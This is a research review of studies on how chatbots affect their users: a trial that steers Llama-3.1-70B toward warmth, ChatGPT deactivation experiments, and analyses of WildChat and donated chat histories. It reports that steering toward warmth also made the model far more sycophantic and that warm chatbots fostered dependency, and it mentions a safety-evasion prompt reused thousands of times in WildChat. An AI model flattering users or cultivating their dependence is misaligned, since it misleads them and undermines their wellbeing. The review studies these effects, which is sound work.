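Kirk and colleagues compared their vector with written instructions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o graded all the replies, including its own, for warmth on a ten-point scale. Each unit of λ raised Llama's score by 2.39 points. The equivalent step in the written instructions raised Claude's by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The two methods were tested on different models, which may account for some of the gap.

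In the second, more decisive test, the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to change its manner. Requests to be less friendly lowered the warmth of the prompted models by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which nearly erased the difference the prompts had created. The steered model's warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point. However, this model was tested at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger steering than anyone in the main trial received, and weaker steering may well be easier to override by request. The unsteered Llama changed its manner about as easily as the prompted models, so Kirk and colleagues left it out of their main comparisons.

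Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works on average, but its effects vary from one input to the next and it is unreliable for many behaviours, so it made sense to test this vector on people before relying on it. In a calibration study, 297 participants rated and ranked conversations with differently steered versions of the model. Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and participants noticed little loss of coherence for λ between −1 and +1.

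Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. Participants with a warmer chatbot were therefore probably also talking to a more flattering one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had a related problem in their three-week trial, which varied flattery through prompts, because people may well experience agreement as warmth.

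### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main study began with 2,028 British adults from Prolific, in proportions that matched the census for age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. They also randomised two other features:

- **Topic.** Half of the participants talked about their emotional and personal lives, choosing from a menu of 25 subjects. The other half debated British policy issues with a chatbot that had instructions to argue in favour of a given position.
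- **Memory.** For half of the participants, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For the others, it started afresh every day.

This makes 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. That is too few people to conclude much about any single combination, so most results compare everyone who had either warm version with everyone who had either cold one.

Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91.2%) reached the end, and dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups. That is a high rate for a month of daily tasks. In the Talk2AI study, only 31% of the people who registered for the four weekly debates finished.

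A further 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and then no more contact with the chatbot. Of these, 1,303 answered a final survey a month later. The researchers randomised the chatbot's features within this group too, but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for a single session, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

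Because the experiment tested whether people become dependent on conversational AI, it had to protect participants in case they did. The study passed two ethics reviews, one at Oxford and one at the institute. Every chat window had a button for ending the session and reporting harm, which participants pressed only for technical faults. Each week they received links to National Health Service pages or to balanced news coverage, depending on their topic. At the end, the researchers explained what they had been studying and gave everyone reading material on relationships between people and AI.

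### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists distinguish between "liking" an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and "wanting" it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after the enjoyment has faded. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether warm chatbots could similarly keep users wanting to talk to them even as they enjoyed it less.

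The table shows how much higher people with a warm chatbot scored than people with a cold one. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.40 | The advantage shrank |
| How engaging it was | +5.44 | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (could be chance) | Stable |
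| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.34 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | Stable |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Asked only before and after |

The warm chatbots made a much better first impression, but their users found them slightly less engaging with each session, while people with cold chatbots slowly came to enjoy them more. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such reactions would overstate how much users enjoy warmth in the long run. But the warm versions were still ahead after 20 sessions, so a developer that trained on a month of ratings would probably still make its chatbot fairly warm.

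The evidence on wanting is more mixed. The researchers measured what they call separation distress with a single question, asking participants whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Most of the increase came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so it may reflect that ending more than a slowly growing attachment. The gap between warm and cold chatbots is harder to explain this way, because both groups faced the same ending.

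The trial also included a behavioural test. After the last survey, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either leave or say goodbye to their chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 43.9% did it, compared with 28.0% of those who had had only one session. Overall, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but rose again for the coldest, perhaps because people were curious how such a formal machine would respond. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards.

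Finally, Kirk and colleagues looked at trends within each person and found that 23.4% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself, because there are four combinations of rising and falling trends, and a quarter of people would show this one if each trend rose or fell at random, with equal odds. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 20 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who had a warm chatbot and talked about emotional topics, it was one more in every 12, compared with those who debated policy with a cold chatbot.

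Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, who argue that researchers use terms like "attachment" and "addiction" too loosely. In classic attachment theory, people want to stay near the person they are attached to, turn to them when distressed, feel safer exploring the world because of them and suffer when separated. The team's criticism is aimed at the field in general, but it also applies to this trial. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with one question, and their question about wanting to discuss problems between sessions comes close to measuring whether people turn to the AI when distressed.

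Addiction would be even harder to establish. According to Dolan, problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things or carrying on despite harm. The researchers allowed participants only one short conversation a day, so the trial could not have detected the uncontrolled use that worries people most. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may do harm by displacing healthier activities, but their trial can't test that either, since everyone spent about the same small amount of time chatting.

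### Too much warmth

Because the researchers could set λ to any value, they could measure a dose-response curve, as a pharmacologist does for a drug. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower for the warmest chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

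This is the finding that most depended on open weights. A team that could change only the system prompt could have compared a friendly chatbot with a formal one, and might have concluded that warmth makes people more attached. But it would have had trouble creating evenly spaced steps between the two, and might have missed the point at which more warmth stops increasing attachment. The trial tested only five doses, so the curve is coarse and the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

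### A month without much effect on well-being

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold chatbots led to nearly the same scores, with a difference of −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and +0.05 for social health. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from each other.) The margins of error exclude average differences much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, so this is reasonably good evidence that warmth made little difference either way within a month. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect also faded over the weeks.

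The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with somewhat worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, however, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, while those who debated policy were better off by 0.16 standard deviations. This suggests that discussing emotions lacked a benefit rather than caused harm, which is why Kirk and colleagues speak of an opportunity cost. It is surprising that debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, and this is one of the comparisons between people who had signed up for different studies. Another trial would be needed to establish whether the benefit is real.

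*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a longer study, with more worrying results, that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so may have made them lonelier. The two results don't contradict each other, because harm might take more than a month to appear, or it might come from using a chatbot for company at all, which a comparison between a warm and a cold chatbot would miss. But the 12-month study did not assign chatbot use at random, so something else may explain the link.

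### From Llama to ChatGPT

To compare their doses with released models, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 grade the warmth of the replies on a ten-point scale. Warmth rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.27, which the researchers warn is close to the dose with the greatest effect.

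That is only loosely true. The trial tested no dose between 0 and 0.5, and 0.27 is about halfway between them. The margin of error runs from 0.21 to 0.39, so the typical model could be nearer to plain Llama than to the version with the strongest effects. The grades are also for single replies through an API, and the same model can behave differently in its maker's app. The main results compare warm chatbots with unusually cold ones, so the effects are probably larger than what a user would notice when switching between two ordinary products.

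The model's age also makes the results harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the best commercial systems. People may have tired of the warm version because warmth from any machine loses its appeal over time, or because this model was repetitive. A better model might stay interesting for longer and keep people feeling understood. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because only the first would necessarily apply to future chatbots.

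Participants also could not choose whether to talk to an AI. When Shi and colleagues asked people to choose a partner for a conversation about their emotions, 155 of the 487 in the final analysis preferred a human. A similar share of Kirk's participants may have spent a month with a companion they would not have sought out. But a third of Kirk's participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products like ChatGPT.

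Heavy AI users and people who liked the idea of a sociable chatbot scored higher on sadness, reliance and future demand. Kirk and colleagues describe these groups as more susceptible. But they ran 104 tests of whether any group responded more strongly to the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional topics, and no result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. These users seem to become more attached to chatbots of every kind, or perhaps just give higher ratings.

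Ibrahim and colleagues guessed that a chatbot with memory would have stronger effects than theirs, which was without memory. In Kirk's trial, memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and made AI seem somewhat more conscious to them, but it had no effect on most measures, even though participants could tell it was there. The memory consisted of short summaries of ten-minute chats, which is modest compared with years of history in a commercial account.

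### What open weights leave to pay for

Anyone can download Llama, and the tools for steering it are free too. PyPI's *Steering vectors for transformer language models in Pytorch / Huggingface* offers a library that works with Llama, Gemma, Mistral and other open models. Kirk and colleagues have also published their code and data. The remaining obstacles are hardware, skilled staff and money for participants.

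The hardware is beyond most psychology departments. At the usual two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights alone take up 140 gigabytes of memory, while a laptop has perhaps 16 or 32. Kirk and colleagues trained their vectors on eight H200 graphics processors, which are expensive data-centre chips, and then had to keep the model running for hundreds of people a day. Few researchers who study loneliness can do all the work this trial required. Kirk trained the models, wrote the chat interface, managed the data collection and analysed the results, while another member of the team looked after the hosting.

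Paying participants probably costs more than people outside the field would guess. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £12 an hour in the experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). At that rate, if each conversation took five to ten minutes, the 37,556 conversations that participants rated in the month-long study would cost between £37,600 and £75,100. This leaves out the surveys, the platform's fees and the single-session study. For comparison, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment on how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, had a fixed budget of $3,000, enough for 200 people to take part in one session of about 40 minutes. Dividing 200 people among Kirk's 20 combinations would put ten in each group.

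The institute is one of the few organisations outside the AI companies that routinely spend such sums. Its two experiments on political action randomised 8,412 and 10,317 people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the Human Influence team's total at more than 80,000 participants in two years. A university group with the same idea and the same free model would need a large grant or a partner like the institute.

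Repeating the trial with a better model would address one of the main doubts about it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so a repeat would not need a model as dated as Llama-3.1-70B. The gap may be even smaller for social influence. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen said that further training had made small and open models as persuasive as the leading ones. Persuasion and companionship are different skills, but both depend heavily on how a model talks to people.

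The strongest newer open models, however, are costly to run because they are much larger. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision, 14 times as much as Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers can compress the weights or rent the hardware, but they can use a steering vector on a rented service only if it gives them control of the running model. Even a team that hosts its own model may send data elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the summaries for their chatbot's memory, so the conversations of about half of their participants passed through a closed model.

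## The deactivation experiment: asking users to stop

Trials that make a chatbot warmer or more flattering can't show how people would fare without a chatbot, because every participant uses one. Researchers can test this with a deactivation experiment, in which they pay a randomly chosen group of regular users to stop using AI. They don't need an API account, model weights or the developer's cooperation, because they don't change the chatbot. The name comes from studies in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts.

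Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Dolan (2026) reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that Zhao chose the design because many experiments had already studied people starting to use AI, and the team wanted to know about sustained use.

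### Fourteen days or one

The team, based mostly at Stanford University, screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The team invited 1,250 people who qualified, and 625 took part between May and July 2026. It randomly assigned 306 to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day.

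The one-day group served as the control. Zhao and colleagues took this design from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), who paid everyone in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* to leave the platform for either one week or six. When both groups give something up, both see themselves as part of a study about doing so. This makes it harder for participants to guess which answers the researchers hope for and gives the control group less reason to drop out.

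A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. It could not detect Gemini use on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to admit it. Among those who finished the two-week phase, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group had followed the rules. The main analysis keeps rule-breakers in their original groups, so it probably understates the effect of actually stopping.

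Participants filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the break, four times during the two weeks and once more two weeks later. They also completed eleven short daily surveys about their mood, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

Participants could earn $22.25 each for the surveys, plus a bonus of $80 for completing a two-week break or $5.71 for a single day. The payments came to at most about $40,200, excluding Prolific's fees and the cost of screening. A grant from OpenAI helped cover the payments. Zhao and colleagues say they decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

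### Less loneliness, but no better mood

The table shows how the two-week group's answers changed compared with the one-day group's, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
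| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The abstract also lists time spent socialising among the significant increases. The average difference between the groups was not significant, but it widened significantly over the two weeks. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Kirk and colleagues likewise found little change in well-being after a month of daily conversations.

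A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. It would move someone with median loneliness to a point where about 54% of the group was lonelier. A single user would hardly notice the change, but it would matter across a billion users.

When asked what they used ChatGPT for most often, 84.4% of participants named productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the past conversations that the team collected. Earlier research on chatbots and loneliness had concentrated on companionship, so it is surprising that a break from a tool used mainly for productivity would affect loneliness at all.

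### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues considered two ways a productivity tool could affect social life. It might save time that people then spend with friends, or it might replace small exchanges, such as asking a parent for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. People make these requests for practical reasons, but they often lead to conversation. The results favour the second explanation, because people had more contact with others when they stopped using the tool.

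There is little direct evidence that people replaced AI with human help. At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, participants said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. If all 263 people who finished in that group answered, that is about 20 people. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking more contact in general, while 42.3% reported little or no change. Others credited spending less time on their devices, a different mechanism that a break from video games might also trigger.

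The team also found that people who socialised more one week into the break were less lonely at the end, and attributed a reduction of 0.025 standard deviations in loneliness to the extra time spent socialising. But because the researchers randomised the break and not the socialising, they can't fully rule out that some people happened to have a good week, which led them both to see more friends and to feel less lonely.

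In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work tasks done with or without AI, and asked how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. Participants said they would be less likely to ask after working with AI, especially when the task was brainstorming. The experiment isolated the use of AI for work, but it measured only what people expected to do in imagined situations.

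Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten heavy users in South Korea keep diaries during four working days without language models. Some turned to other people, and two found them more helpful than the AI. But participants also felt that asking burdened others, and one feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks questions they could easily look up. Several put tasks off until the study was over, which is easy to do for four days or even two weeks. Some of the extra social time in Zhao's experiment may likewise have come from postponing chores.

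The effect on loneliness did not vary with how much time people said they spent on AI each day. This fits poorly with the explanation that AI replaces human contact, because in that case a break should help the heaviest users most. The effect was larger, though, for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That is plausible, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

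### How much the result can bear

Participants knew whether they were on a break. The one-day control group only partly solves this problem, because after the first day only one group was still going without AI. Those people may have expected to become more sociable, or wanted their sacrifice to matter, and answered accordingly. But people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too.

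The follow-up gives a more specific reason for caution. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the records showed no significant difference between the groups. These records leave out other assistants and everyone who declined to share, so both results could be right. Still, if the break led people to underestimate their AI use, it could also have affected their answers about loneliness, which can't be checked against usage records. The University of Calgary is recruiting for a study that will switch participants' chatbot access off and on again, using sensors for brain and heart activity as well as surveys.

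Dropout was also uneven. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, presumably because the two-week group had $80 at stake. If the contented people in the control group lost interest, those who stayed would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and the break would look better than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to account for dropout and got estimates of similar size, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

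The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The team planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what it found. When a study is too small for the effect it measures, statistically significant results tend to exaggerate that effect. Zhao and colleagues had preregistered loneliness and mood as two separate predictions, so they did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would double the unrounded p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. They also departed from their registered plan by using all the survey waves in the main analysis instead of only the first and last, although the planned method gave similar estimates.

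A programmer whose job depends on ChatGPT would probably refuse to stop for $40 a week, and so might someone who confides in it every night. The people who accept are likely to be those who can most easily do without it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about dependent users, who might find a break much more painful or benefit from it much more.

### What social media researchers learned first

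Allcott and colleagues count seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Their own was far larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They ran it with Meta, which owns both platforms, placed the invitations in users' feeds and deactivated the accounts. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with one week without it. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041 and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Zhao found no effect on mood, but that study's 625 people were too few to reliably detect a benefit this small.

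Meta's experiment also tracked what some participants did on their phones. Those who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. Earlier studies had relied on participants' own reports, which had not made this clear. Zhao and colleagues didn't track phone use either, so their participants' reports of having more free time deserve the same suspicion.

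Across the wider literature, the benefits of giving up social media are small or uncertain. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled randomised trials and found a slight improvement in well-being, whereas PsyPost reports on another pooled analysis that found no significant change in positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction. Findings on loneliness also conflict. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a randomised experiment in which up to four weeks of abstinence did not change loneliness, and *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites another in which it rose. Chatbots might give a clearer result because giving up ChatGPT does not cut people off from friends, whereas leaving Instagram removes contact with friends as well as a distraction.

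The method has a poor record on quality. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, mainly because of selection bias and because participants knew what they were giving up, which no design can hide from them. But non-experimental methods may well be worse. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual ones to their own data, the answers were wrong in unpredictable directions.

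Larger samples would at least make small effects easier to detect. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to test the effect of cutting social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries. By the usual formula, two groups of 4,000 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. A chatbot study of that size could settle whether Zhao's result is real, and the blocking software already exists.

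### What stopping can't show

A break removes all of a chatbot's features at once, including its flattery, its memory and its availability at any hour. A developer therefore could not learn from the experiment which of these to change, even if the result were perfectly reliable. Researchers would have to vary the chatbot itself to find that out.

The experiment also cannot prove that the productivity use was to blame. Only about a fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes, and the others gave up occasional personal conversations as well as productivity use. Because participants have no chatbot conversations during the break, a change in loneliness cannot be connected to anything the chatbot said. The chat histories from before the break show what participants gave up, but not whether a particular reply kept someone from phoning a friend.

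Everyone else also kept using AI during the break. In interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students said that when they asked classmates for help, the classmates often passed on a chatbot's answer or told them to ask it themselves. One person's break can't restore a habit of mutual help that a whole class or office has lost, so a society using less AI could have a larger effect than one person stopping.

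Finally, stopping is not the reverse of starting. People who have relied on ChatGPT for two years may have lost touch with colleagues they used to ask, or may enjoy the break partly because it is new. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, instead asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The half given this instruction became lonelier and ate dinner alone more often than the control group, which carried on as usual.

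That result agrees with Zhao's, and the experiment likewise didn't need a developer's involvement. But it concerns personal conversations, and the control group's instruction to carry on "as usual" could include using AI. Neither experiment shows how people would be living now if they had never started using chatbots. People who still don't use them are an obvious comparison, but they probably differ from users in age, work and much else, and researchers can't randomly assign people to have avoided ChatGPT since 2022.

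## WildChat and donated histories: conversations supplied by users

A deactivation experiment can show that people fare differently without a chatbot, but researchers need the conversations themselves to learn what the chatbot said. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only researchers at the leading AI companies can see such records in detail, which makes their findings hard for others to check.

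Outsiders have also obtained conversations from users, in two main ways. Some offer a free chatbot to people who agree to let them keep the logs. Others ask people to hand over the history stored in their own accounts, a method called data donation.

### Free chatbots in exchange for logs

Meta used the first method before ChatGPT existed, opening its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website on 5 August 2022. The terms of use allowed Meta to publish selected conversations for research. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, released more than 353,000 of them after removing identifying details. They wanted to train a better chatbot, but about 30% of participants made this harder by trying to trick BlenderBot or sending it toxic messages. Many people visit a demonstration to test it, so their conversations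 are a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot they use every day.

Meta had built BlenderBot itself, but a group based mostly at Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI showed that outsiders could collect logs in the same way using another company's models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) describes how the group put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement about data collection and then confirm in a second window that their data "may be published or shared". The team suspended the GPT-4 version from July to October 2023 for lack of budget.

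The first release contained about a million conversations. Each came with the time, the model, the user's country and state, and a code standing in for the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Because the conversations have dates, outsiders could see the effect of OpenAI's model update on 27 June 2023, after which the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply.

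The users were not typical, although it is hard to say exactly how they differed. Zhao, Ren and colleagues warn that Hugging Face attracts IT workers, which could lead to many coding questions. But in a sample of English conversations, only 6.7% were about coding, while 61.9% were classed as general assistance and creative writing. Their second warning, that anonymity attracts people with something to hide, fits the data better. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of the messages that OpenAI's filter caught were sexual. A few people can also greatly affect such counts. One prompt for getting round the model's safety rules appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

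An extended release, WildChat-4.8M, runs from 9 April 2023 to 31 July 2025. Outside researchers study WildChat directly and have also used it to try out questions meant for Anthropic's Claude data. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed its 37,845 Australian conversations and classified most of them as work-related. OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT found that more than 70% of use worldwide was unrelated to work, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. Ma and colleagues counted academic and other productivity-oriented requests as work, which may explain some of the difference. Australians may also use ChatGPT differently, and people who seek out a free chatbot on Hugging Face may have different needs from people who open ChatGPT on their phones.

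WildChat is much less useful for studying how people change. About 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and each "user" is an IP address, which a family may share. One person may also use several addresses in a day. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses late in the period, which seem to come largely from something other than ordinary conversation. Its analysis excludes data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this activity.

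Finally, people may behave differently when they know that strangers will read what they type. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a link. These users decided to share a conversation only after it was over, but they presumably shared the ones they were happy for others to see. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in this collection, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. If being watched mainly made people behave better, WildChat should have had the lower rate.

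### Donating a ChatGPT history

Data donation avoids some of these problems because people had most of the conversations before they heard of the study. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For ChatGPT users, this includes their conversation history.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited 300 people through Prolific. Participants followed instructions for requesting their data from OpenAI, then uploaded it to a website the researchers had built. They had to donate their conversations but could choose whether to include uploaded files, conversations they had shared with others and their ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The researchers did not collect the file with the account holder's name, email address and phone number. Participants then completed a survey about themselves and their use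 of chatbots.

About half of the participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply. They could take part because OpenAI also lets users outside Europe export their histories. If a company offered exports only where the law required them, such studies would be much harder to run elsewhere.

Collecting the donations was also cheap. Participants received $2 for the survey, $5 for their conversations and up to $5 more for optional items, so paying 300 people cost at most $3,600 before Prolific's fees. The team received 825,672 turns, each a message and a reply, dating back as far as December 2022.

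To compare these histories with WildChat, the researchers applied their own entry requirements of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to WildChat's 2.6 million users. Only 837 qualified, and the researchers selected 300 of them at random.

| | All of WildChat-4.8M | 300 frequent WildChat users | 300 donated histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Average turns per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
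| Average period of activity | 2 days | 333 days | 714 days |
| Average duration of a conversation | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |

The last figure probably reflects people returning to old conversations after days or weeks, which is easy in their own ChatGPT accounts. Even frequent WildChat users had much shorter conversations, so the collection method affects conversation length as well as who is in the data.

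The topics also differed. Health was the most common topic in the donated histories (10.1%), followed by finance (9.4%), role play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two projects sorted conversations differently. Still, a study based on WildChat alone could easily have underestimated how often people ask ChatGPT about their health.

### Warmer replies and more suggestions

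The donated histories bear on several worries Weidinger and colleagues raised in 2021. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as claims to be glad or sorry, rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024, while users' own messages changed much less. This suggests that the conversations became more human-like because OpenAI changed its models, not because people wrote differently. The measure is broad, though, since most of the human-like messages from ChatGPT contained claims to personhood such as "I", and most of those from users contained "you", which is hard to avoid when addressing a chatbot.

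People also began to use ChatGPT more as a companion. The share of participants who did so at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. This figure would rise even if people merely used ChatGPT more, because someone who sends 200 messages a month is more likely to have a companionable exchange than someone who sends 20. The average share of each person's turns that were companionable is more informative, and it also rose, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

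After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The researchers counted any case in which the user accepted a follow-up or supplied information ChatGPT had asked for, such as saying yes when ChatGPT offered to turn a recipe into a shopping list. The increase shows that ChatGPT gained influence over where conversations went, but much of this steering may be harmless.

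GPT-4o labelled the conversations behind all these figures. When the researchers checked 262 turns by hand, GPT-4o was right about steering 75% of the time and about whether ChatGPT was acting as a companion, adviser or assistant 72% of the time. Human labellers also disagreed fairly often. Errors of this size matter less for a jump from 11% to 50% than for a rise from 5.7% to 9.1%.

The trends have another weakness, because the early conversations come only from people who were still using ChatGPT when the study recruited them in 2025. Other participants started using it later, so the mix of people changes between 2023 and 2025, and some of the apparent change in use could come from the new users.

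### Donors in other countries and on other platforms

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used the same method in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and received 202,590 conversations. They did not require participants to have at least 100 conversations, and the median participant had 60, so their sample includes lighter users. The sample has more men than women, and all participants do paid work online.

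They found that the share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, grew from a few percent to a fifth or more in every country. The share also grew within individual users' histories, so new users can't explain all of the growth.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's results partly support OpenAI's report. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. Work therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of conversations, which agrees with OpenAI's figure of more than 70% for non-work use if coursework counts as non-work. But OpenAI's broad categories left out much local detail. When they used software to group the conversations without fixed categories, the groups included translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and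 self-reflection in Brazil.

Researchers can also have a company recruit participants. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Measure Protocol paid 2,626 American users for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, which contained over 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. The researchers looked for moments in conversations about money and health when users repeated themselves or asked what an answer meant. These moments were not consistently more common with longer answers. Varied vocabulary was associated with less repetition when answers were short, but this association weakened as answers got longer. Repeating a question is only an indirect sign of confusion, and users who are too confused to continue may close the app instead.

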